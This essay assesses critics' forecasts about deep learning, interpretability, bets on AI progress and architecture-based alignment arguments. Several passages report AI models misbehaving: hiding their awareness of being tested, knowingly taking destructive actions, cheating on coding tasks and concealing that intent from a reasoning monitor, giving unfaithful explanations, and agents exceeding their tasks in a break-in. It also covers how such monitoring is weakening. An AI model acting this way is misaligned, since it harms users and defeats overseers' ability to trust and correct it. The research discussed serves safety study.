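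Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they could not find a way to combine sparse autoencoders with simpler methods that consistently beat the simpler methods alone. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that probes also fail on new combinations of concepts when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and that better sparse methods may still solve the problem.

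The success of probes counts against the strongest reading of "black box", because it shows that information about harmful intent can be easy to extract. But a probe doesn't explain how the model uses that information. Researchers also have to know what to look for and collect examples of it, which is difficult if they are worried about a hidden goal that nobody has seen before.

### Internal evidence in release assessments

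Both of these companies' interpretability teams have since become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. The change was partly a response to urgent problems, but it also suggests that a complete explanation is still a long way off.

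Some newer tools produce much more readable results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy learns to describe a list of activations in ordinary language, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry real information, but it does not directly reward them for being true, and a fluent description could be partly invented. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents with other tools.

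Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In preliminary results reported in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that an improved version more reliably picked out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Anthropic now uses internal evidence when it assesses models for release. Before it released Claude Opus 4.6, the language descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, stated that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could apparently distinguish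 most tests from real use, though awareness of being tested had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

Developers could not easily have learned these things from behaviour alone. The Mythos result is especially useful because a model that does damage by mistake needs a different remedy from one that represents an action as wrong and takes it anyway. But finding evidence of a problem is easier than establishing that there is none. METR's judgement in October that catastrophic risk was low rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, which suggests that evidence from their internals was not yet strong enough to support it alone.

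### Reasoning that people can read

The most useful view into recent models comes from reading their written reasoning, and it arose largely by accident. Developers trained models to write out long chains of reasoning because this improved their answers. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the actions. The investigators of the July 2026 break-in also relied on written reasoning to establish that agents recognised they were exceeding their assigned tasks.

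Marcus did not foresee that LLMs would write their reasoning in ordinary language. In 2018 he discussed unsupervised learning, which includes training a network to predict what comes next, and saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". That kind of training later made such written reasoning possible.

But a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Claude had presumably learned this explanation from how people explain addition, separately from learning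 to add.

That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand can be misleading too. Also in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%. Training can make the problem worse. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

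In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. The same month, Lindsey gave the examples of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI had found less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Supervisors may therefore have to rely more on tools that read activations, which so far give only partial explanations.

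### Readable rules and unreadable systems

Researchers knew long before LLMs that symbolic systems have their own difficulties. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, could list the rules behind any recommendation. But when William Clancey tried to use these rules for teaching, he found that they often left out the reasons behind them, as he explained in 1983. For example, one rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight, but it didn't include the reason, which is that the drug can stain developing teeth. A doctor needs to know this to decide when a dangerous infection justifies an exception.

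Rule-based programs can also become harder to maintain as they grow. Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to work out which parts a customer's computer needed. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed well, but it had become so hard to modify that the company was rewriting it in a new language. An engineer could read any single rule but could not predict from it alone how changing it would affect the rest.

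The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme example. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the original 17 million lines. Landymore quotes Alpöge as later admitting that he thought he couldn't "produce anything readable anyway" and suspected that most of the proof was unnecessary. The version of about 76,000 lines that followed supports that suspicion, though people can't necessarily understand a shorter formal proof.

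In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede explain why a proof can be explicit without being intelligible. Ordinary proofs leave gaps, assume shared background knowledge and often contain small mistakes, yet other mathematicians can grasp the ideas in them. A formal proof states every definition and inference, and a machine can check it even if nobody grasps any of the ideas. "Empty" seems too harsh, since mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But the distinction is sound, and it means that an AI system could reason entirely in flawless logic and still be incomprehensible to its supervisors.

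As the proof also shows, the real advantage of symbols is that people can sometimes trust a result without understanding how a system reached it. The Riemann hypothesis is short enough for experts to confirm that it is stated correctly, and Lean checks everything else. This would help with alignment wherever developers can state exactly what they want, for example that a program must never send a payment above a fixed limit. But nobody has stated as precisely what it means not to deceive a user, so a checker can't verify that.

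Symbols are also easier to correct. A programmer who finds a faulty rule can rewrite it and be certain that the new rule is in place, even if its wider effects are unclear. Lindsey and colleagues' edits to Claude's poems worked 70% of the time, which is impressive for a neural network but would not satisfy a programmer.

| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning "thus far is not sufficiently transparent" (Marcus, 2018) | Limit, "thus far" | Held | Researchers of the time could explain little of what large networks computed |
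| Networks will remain black boxes (the same claim, read as a forecast) | Limit | Held in a weaker form | Researchers can now find and edit many features, but they cannot explain a whole model or rule out hidden problems |
| Unsupervised learning brings "no advance" towards interpretability (Marcus, 2018), read as a forecast | Limit | Failed | Sparse autoencoders learn features without labels, and models trained to predict text can write out reasoning that people can partly rely on |
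| Opacity might not matter if systems are robust and self-contained enough (Marcus, 2018) | Limit, hedged | Open | Current models are neither, so nobody has been able to test this |
| People can inspect and debug systems built from symbols (implied by Marcus, 2018) | Remedy | Held in a weaker form | They can read and correct individual rules, but large rule systems and formal proofs can still defeat human understanding |

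## How did the dated forecasts and bets turn out?

Most of the critics' predictions, including those about opacity, had no date, so supporters can always say it is too early to judge them. A bet sets the deadline, the test and the judge in advance. Few of the critics' claims have become bets, and no leading critic was on either side of the best-known bet that has reached its deadline.

### Five pictures for $100

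In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could usually draw all the things in a request but often combined them wrongly. Given a request for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, for example, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. This is the same problem as in the "John loves the girl" example, but with pictures. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog that a slightly better language model would probably fix most such errors, and that he expected them to go away with "a few months of future research". A reader, Vitor, replied that a true solution seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI.

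Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms they agreed:

- On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail.
- The model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, one of the ten was right in every detail.
- The loser would pay $100, and the blogger Gwern would settle any disagreement.

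Three months later Alexander announced, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, that Google's Imagen had already done it. Readers protested, so Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI asked his staff to grade the pictures. They accepted only one of the three that Alexander had counted as successes. They rejected the other two because the llama had no clear bell and the farmer's basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet stayed open.

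| Date | Best system tested | Prompts right, out of 5 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 5 | Gwern |

A separate post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave Imagen 3 four out of five, so judges could differ by a point on the same model. Progress was also slower than many people expected. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, had a community forecast of 90%, but the answer was no.

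Gwern agreed in 2025 that Alexander had won. Vitor was wrong that the task needed general AI, but Alexander had predicted a "few months" and it took three years. The result doesn't show that size alone was enough, because OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generation into a language model, whereas DALL-E 2 was a separate image model steered by text. This fits Alexander's guess about better language models more closely than the idea that the same design only had to be made larger.

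### What Marcus disputed

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won his bet but denied that image models had mastered composition. He argued that the prompts had been public for three years and could have leaked into training data. When he asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a failure, with a long prompt about a fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a complicated instruction after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove this.

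Marcus was right that five prompts cannot establish a general ability. But he also reported that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2 and correctly drew a scene he had devised, in which a scientist at a nightclub balanced a basketball on a frisbee. So leakage cannot explain all the improvement.

He then predicted that counterexamples would still be "easy to find" in late 2027 because of "limitations inherent in LLMs". He had found half a dozen in under an hour, which is a usable standard for "easy". If people can still find them that quickly in late 2027, he will be right about the failures, but not necessarily about their cause.

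The two men's wider argument is about scaling, the practice of making models larger and training them on more data. In a later comment on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus said his main claim in 2022 had been that pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. A reader answered that newer models handled all the examples he had once published against GPT-2. Both can be right, since the ARC scores showed that reasoning improved most when developers trained models to reason at length, not when they only made them larger. Marcus's claim about pure scaling has held, but it is much narrower than the claim that LLMs will not reason, and it does not particularly support adding symbols.

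### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus's most detailed bet is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks.

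If Brundage thinks his probability of winning is p, he breaks even when p × $2,000 = (1 − p) × $20,000, so p = 20/22, or about 91%. Both men have pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, and the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes. The break-even point stays the same, because Brundage gives up control of $20,000 for a chance p of directing $22,000. Marcus breaks even at about 9%, though he asked readers not to infer his confidence from the odds.

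Early in 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, his expected loss was $16,260.

Judges approved by both men will decide what is technically feasible at a modest cost, so a task can count even if nobody has attempted it. The terms suggest that a modest cost could be $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. They allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems. The list leaves out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

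No panel has ruled on any task, so the assessments below are provisional. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of other people's forecasts, Jessica Taylor thought at the end of 2025 that AI could "perhaps" do the second task.

| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Provisional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventions | Little direct evidence | Unclear |
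| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the text | Taylor's "perhaps", and models have improved since | Probably feasible |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without hallucinations | Epoch's staff would have revised or rejected every draft the models gave them in October | Not shown |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC's unfamiliar games, but they are small | Close |
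| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Software can check citations, but models still state false facts | Unclear |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Models write long programs, but "bug-free" is a standard few people meet | Not shown |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | No generally accepted example | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No generally accepted example | Not shown |
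| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Most of OpenAI's October theorems came from a single prompt, but judges may not count mathematics as science | Arguable |
| Convert published proofs into a form that software can check | AI systems have put several major results into Lean | Close |

Ernest Davis had framed the last task as converting "arbitrary proofs", and the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how it was set up. In the revised test, the AI has to convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics. Each paper may rely only on theorems that formal libraries already contain, or that a limited amount of extra reading can connect to those libraries.

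That makes the test easier in one way, but much harder because a system must succeed on all 20 papers. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers has only a 36% chance of doing so, and an even chance requires a success rate of about 96.6%. The prediction market *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, based on an earlier version of Marcus's claim, requires success on only 75% of the year's new mathematics papers. Traders put the chance of that at 82%. A system that just met that standard would have about a 0.3% chance of passing the 20-paper test.

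The evidence from 2026 is strong but indirect. The system that put the disproof of Erdős's conjecture into Lean came closest to this task, but it assumed a deep theorem without proving it. The Riemann proof was written in Lean from the start, which is a different task from translating a human's proof. A translator has to work out which steps the author left out, while a system that writes its own proof can choose a route that suits the software.

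Marcus sees much less progress. On 2 September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of these tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That count is defensible if "solved" means that someone has demonstrated the whole task reliably. But the judges must decide what is feasible, and by that standard the count is too low. By December, two or three tasks looked within reach or already achievable.

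Brundage is still in a difficult position because he can lose at most two tasks and still win the bet. If AI writes neither Pulitzer-calibre books nor Oscar-calibre screenplays, he has to win all of the other eight. Even if each of those had an independent 90% chance, he would win all eight only 43% of the time, far below the 91% he needs. But a Marcus victory would be weak evidence for his theory. Almost no human can write a Pulitzer-calibre book, so an AI could fail to do so even if it had symbols and innate knowledge.

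### Bets about mathematics, and offers without a reply

Christian Szegedy, a founding scientist at Elon Musk's company xAI who now works on formal mathematics, bet François Chollet that AI would become a superhuman mathematician by 2026. The podcast *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* discusses the bet. The results of 2026 favour Szegedy if "superhuman" means solving problems that had defeated every mathematician. They do not settle the bet if it means doing every part of the job better, including choosing which questions are worth asking, because Alpöge had guided Claude to the right approach for the Riemann proof.

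Marcus avoided taking a side on the results OpenAI released in October. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the new system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence), or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality. He fairly complained that OpenAI had said too little about its method for outsiders to tell which. But his statement allows for both outcomes, so it can't count as a correct forecast of either.

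Marcus has been more definite with Musk. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's expectation of AGI by 2029. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million against it, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million (*$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*). Musk did not reply. Taylor later marked Musk's guess "mostly false", noting that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered another $1 million bet, and Musk did not reply to that one either.

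### Marcus's yearly predictions

Marcus also publishes forecasts each year and grades them himself. *25 AI Predictions for 2025* opens with his grades for 2024. He judged his seven core predictions "pretty much right on the money", since most models were still at about the level of GPT-4, with "a possible asterisk" for OpenAI's o3. That exception should count heavily, because the preview of o3 had just far outscored GPT-4o on ARC. He was more candid about his funding forecast, writing that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, but it then raised money at a valuation of over $150 billion.

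For 2025 he made 17 predictions with high confidence, six with medium confidence and two with low confidence. The high-confidence predictions included no AGI, no system that could do more than four of the Brundage tasks, and AI replacing less than 10% of the workforce. He counted 16 of the 17 as correct that December in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. If "high confidence" meant 90%, his Brier score would be about 0.06, which is excellent. Taylor independently agreed with him about the Brundage tasks.

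The score overstates how well he forecast, though, because nine of the 17 predictions were mainly that something would continue. For example, he predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue, profits would stay modest, and hallucinations would continue to "haunt" generative AI. The last of these is also hard to score, because it isn't clear how rare hallucinations would have to become for it to be wrong. His prediction against Musk deserves more credit, since Musk had publicly said the opposite.

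His count leaves out the two low-confidence predictions, which are more interesting. One was that generative AI might play an important part in a large cyberattack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which arguably counts. The other was that 2025 might bring no general leap, only models like o1 that were good at tasks with plenty of high-quality synthetic data and slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere. "Slightly" was too pessimistic in the longer run, but he gave quite a good description of the gap between checkable and open-ended work before most of the evidence for it existed.

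His predictions for 2026 are harder to mark:

- *No AGI in 2026 or 2027.* This has held so far on any definition that requires doing a professional's job, since the leading models still failed Epoch's standards for its own staff in November.
- *Household humanoid robots will be "all demo and very little product".* This looks right. In September Marcus quoted Rodney Brooks as saying that no deployed humanoid robot was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. Brooks has made similar predictions himself, so he isn't a neutral judge.
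- *Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI will escalate.* Marcus gave no measure of this, and the answer depends on whether a chatbot that runs code is neurosymbolic.
- *People will remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble.* He added that valuations might go up before they fell, so a new high in 2026 would not refute him.
- *The backlash against generative AI will grow.* It did, and by late September fears of AI "losing control" had reached the White House.

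He also predicted that his forecasts would be less accurate than in 2025, because the field had become more open to ideas other than LLMs and so might make real progress. The year did bring surprising progress, but most of it came from LLMs.

### A machine-scored set of 2,218 claims

Yearly lists cover only the predictions Marcus chose to number. Dave Goldblatt tried to cover everything in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (March 2026). He used language models to extract 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022, and to compare them with the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Of the claims that could be checked against that evidence, more were right than wrong. Marcus's specific technical criticisms did best, and his warnings about security flaws were among the strongest groups. His forecasts of a market crash did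 badly. This agrees with his own view that he had judged the technology better than he had judged the investors.

The method has serious weaknesses, many of which came up in a discussion among programmers on the news site frontpage. Claude scored all 2,218 claims by its own judgement, without a published table of evidence. ChatGPT separately sorted claims into 164 themes and checked them against AI companies' own documents. According to Goldblatt, the two agreed about security and the bubble but not about borderline cases. Nobody checked the verdicts by hand. He conceded that it is circular to have an LLM score claims about LLMs, and said he had no clean answer beyond inviting people to check the data. Agreement between two LLMs is only modest reassurance, because they learned from much of the same text and may share its mistakes.

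One reader pointed out that a company's blog is unlikely to confirm complaints about the company, which would bias ChatGPT's scores against Marcus. Repetition probably biases the total in his favor. If the 164 themes cover the whole set, they average about 14 claims each, so a correct point about hallucinations could be counted many times. Another reader suggested linking claims into chains and giving less credit to true claims used to support false ones. That seems a good idea, since it is easier to be right that "LLMs make mistakes" than that the industry will therefore collapse.

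The scoring also has a cutoff of 2 March, before OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture and the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. A new scoring would probably lower Marcus's marks on reasoning and raise them on security. People could quickly improve on the present scoring by checking a random sample of 200 claims by hand, which would let them estimate the share he got right to within about seven percentage points.

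### Almost everyone expected too little

Marcus's record means little without a comparison to other forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. So did Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

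Taylor's review of forecasts about 2025 found nearly the opposite, that most had overestimated AI. One person expected AI to score 75% on a difficult benchmark by the end of that year, but the best score was 37.2%. Taylor warned, however, that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI. Todd instead compared whole groups, over a period that included most of 2026. Marcus can therefore compare well with the most vocal optimists of 2025 and still have underestimated AI.

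People with no attachment to innate knowledge or symbols have also lost bets against AI. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu challenged a claim that extremely dangerous systems could well be three to seven years away. Both conceded in 2023. In 2025 Besiroglu switched sides and bet Litt that within five years AI could write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal, for no more than $100,000 each. Litt had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Underestimating AI was a very common mistake in these years, so on its own it is weak evidence against a nativist or neurosymbolic critic's theory.

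By the same standard, correct forecasts that most people shared, such as doubting that AGI would arrive in 2025, deserve less credit. Marcus's distinctive claim was that progress from scaling was running out. In December 2025 he wrote that many people would agree the field had reached "a point of diminishing returns for scaling". Todd reports that all four sources of progress he had identified, including training on more text, have kept working so far.

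Company leaders were the main group in Todd's review that was too optimistic, and only slightly. What they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. Marcus was often right to doubt their dates, but if deep learning lacked an essential ingredient, their forecasts should have been wrong by far more than a year.

| Claim | Kind | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composing pictures correctly is "AI-complete" (Vitor, 2022) | Limit | Failed | ChatGPT got all five prompts right in 2025 without being general AI |
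| Failures of composition will be easy to find at the end of 2027 (Marcus, 2025) | Reliability | Open | The date has not come |
| Pure scaling of training data will not solve hallucinations and reasoning (Marcus, on his 2022 view) | Limit | Held | Reasoning improved most with a different kind of training, and hallucinations remain |
| No system will do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025 (Marcus, 2024) | Limit | Held | Taylor agreed, and thought AI could perhaps do one |
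| AI will do fewer than eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 (Marcus's side of the bet) | Limit | Open | No panel has ruled, though Brundage needs nearly everything to go his way |
| Household humanoid robots will be mostly demonstrations in 2026 (Marcus, 2025) | Reliability | Held | Brooks saw no productive ones in September |
| 2025 will be remembered as the peak of the AI bubble (Marcus, 2025) | Market forecast | Open | He allowed for valuations to rise first |
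| AI will not be a superhuman mathematician by 2026 (Chollet's side of the bet) | Limit | Open | The answer depends on what "superhuman" covers |

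## How much should this record count for arguments that alignment is hard because of architecture?

The critics' forecasts and bets were mostly about what AI would be able to do. Several researchers now make similar arguments about alignment. They start from how a system is built or trained and conclude that it can't be made safe, or can't be shown to be safe, without some added ingredient. Not all of these researchers are structure-first critics, so the critics' record counts against their arguments only as far as they share the critics' reasoning.

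### Designed drives, guardrails and proofs

Steven Byrnes studies how to align a hypothetical future AI that learns the way a brain does. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), he argues about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people:

1. An AI that invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work.
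2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that lead to outcomes it wants, or it imitates people.
3. A system that searches will use any means available. If its designers teach it that lying is bad, it learns that getting caught lying is bad.
4. Imitation can't take a system far beyond what people have already done, so superintelligence has to come from search.
5. It will therefore be ruthless unless designers give it something like human social instincts, and nobody yet knows how.

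Byrnes exempts today's LLMs, because he thinks they get their abilities mostly by imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless. But he doesn't think feedback from people would make a different kind of system safe. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he points out that such feedback can't distinguish lasting niceness from niceness that ends when betrayal would benefit the system. As an invented example, suppose a model's behaviour after learning to predict text is 60% lastingly nice, 3% temporarily nice and 37% neither. Feedback can remove the 37%, but the ratio of lasting to temporary niceness stays at 20 to 1. Byrnes expects training that rewards only success to lower that ratio.

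In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun wrote that LLMs "are not controllable" and that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". An LLM writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

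His alternative is a system that plans. It uses a learned model of the world to predict where each possible sequence of actions would lead, then picks the sequence with the lowest total penalty. One part of the penalty measures how far the predicted result is from the goal. The rest comes from "guardrail" objectives, which designers fix permanently and apply to every predicted step. A household robot's guardrails might add an enormous penalty to any plan that moves a knife towards a person.

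Byrnes considers this kind of system ruthless by default, and he has argued separately that LeCun's design has an unsolved alignment problem. A guardrail covers only harms that the designers described and the world model predicts, and a planner will find the easiest way around it. Both men doubt that LLMs lead to superintelligence, but at least one of them must be wrong about whether planners are safe.

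*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification, or at least that the probability it won't is below some limit. The paper argues that tests alone can't provide this assurance. OpenAI and outside experts tested ChatGPT's underlying models for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only while being tested.

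They argue mainly that if a network has only passed tests, nobody has a guarantee that it is safe, even if it is. They concede that there may be other ways to get a guarantee, such as extracting a readable version of what the network does and proving things about that version. Any guarantee is only as good as the world model and specification it relies on.

Other people draw the opposite conclusion, that because networks learned grammar, planning and moral judgement after critics said they couldn't, they may learn to be aligned too. *Alignment will happen by default*, an online essay, cites the models' behaviour to argue that alignment with people's intentions "is basically happening". It describes today's models as "really nice and somewhat naive", even though developers keep training them harder. These observations are better evidence than the critics' mistakes, because they are at least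 about how the models behave.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) is the classic example of a sound result about networks that people applied too widely. A perceptron has many simple detectors that each take input from part of an image, and it adds up their outputs using learned weights. If the total exceeds a threshold, it outputs yes. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can't determine whether an image has an odd number of black dots unless at least one detector takes input from the whole image.

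The simplest case has two dots and a detector for each. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 if its dot is present and 0 if not, and let the perceptron output "odd" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t.

- With only the first dot, the answer should be yes, so w₁ > t.
- With only the second, it should also be yes, so w₂ > t.
- With neither, it should be no, so t must be at least 0.
- With both, it should be no, so w₁ + w₂ can't exceed t.

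But if w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t, and t isn't negative, their sum is greater than t. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no amount of training can find them.

One extra unit solves the problem. If that unit's output, h, is 1 only when both dots are present, the network can answer "odd" whenever x₁ + x₂ − 2h is greater than 0.5. Researchers in 1969 knew that additional layers could do this, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert suspected that many-layered networks would be a dead end too. They called this "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Many readers ignored that caution and thought the book had shown that neural networks in general were hopeless. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, could train the extra layers. The theorem is still true, but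 it doesn't apply to the networks people now use.

A lack of strong rivals can also mislead people. In the 1970s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a system that manipulates symbols has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Rosenbloom explains that they were generalising from evidence, not proving a theorem. Part of the evidence that symbols were necessary was that other approaches, including neural networks, had achieved much less. That was true at the time, but it couldn't rule out better networks later. Russin and colleagues recount how philosophers likewise called built-in compositional structure the "only game in town" for explaining how people understand new sentences.

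Byrnes's second step has the same weakness, because he lists two explanations and eliminates one. A commenter on his essay suggested a third possibility, that a system might first imitate people and then learn to pursue outcomes while keeping human-like goals. Byrnes replied that a long period of independent learning would dilute away the influence of the human data. He may be right, but he is predicting the result of training that nobody has done yet.

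### Four questions to ask

*Perceptrons* suggests asking what any argument from architecture proves, which systems and kinds of training it covers, and which tools or methods it excludes.

| Argument | What it proves | Systems | Training | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky and Papert on perceptrons | Some patterns need a detector that covers the whole image | One layer of learned weights | Any | Further learned layers |
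| LeCun on LLMs | (1 − e)ⁿ shrinks towards zero | Any process with constant, independent and permanent errors | Any that leaves e above some fixed level | Checking and rewriting |
| Byrnes on superintelligence | Nothing formally; he argues by elimination and from experience with earlier agents | Powerful future agents that search for outcomes | Rewards without designed social drives | Techniques that nobody has invented yet |
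| Dalrymple and colleagues on testing | Tests give no guarantee about untested situations without further assumptions | Any system that people judge only by its behaviour | Any | Proofs about the network itself, which they allow might work |

LeCun's argument most resembles *Perceptrons*, because its mathematics is correct and the dispute is over where it applies. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula assumes every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and the system never recovers from one. At a 1% error rate per token, the chance of a fully correct answer halves about every 70 tokens; at 0.1%, about every 700.

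When a model writes a proof in Lean, the software rejects faulty steps and the model can rewrite them. The shorter Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which researchers at Anthropic posted in November 2026, has about 76,000 lines. If each line had a 0.1% chance of a permanent error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 10⁻³³. Miranda suggests a different formula for systems that can recover from errors. If a system goes wrong with probability e at each step and recovers with probability r, then in the long run it is on track r/(e + r) of the time. With e at 1% and r at 20%, that is 95%, however long the task. Miranda proposes measuring whether this formula or the one for permanent errors better fits real models working with a checker.

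LeCun's 2024 slides also listed mathematics and using tools such as calculators among the things LLMs were not good for. This described the models of the time, but if compounding errors had been the reason, LLMs should have remained bad at long proofs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun said systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". This distinction keeps the claim about pure LLMs defensible, but makes it much less relevant to the systems companies sell.

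The formula is more worrying when applied to actions. An agent can rewrite a line of a proof, but it may not be able to recover a payment or a deleted file. If one action in 100,000 does permanent damage, the chance of completing a million actions without any such damage is about 0.005%. However, a person or one of LeCun's planners with the same error rate would face the same odds, so this is a reason to restrict irreversible actions, not an argument against LLMs in particular.

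### What a bad record can tell us

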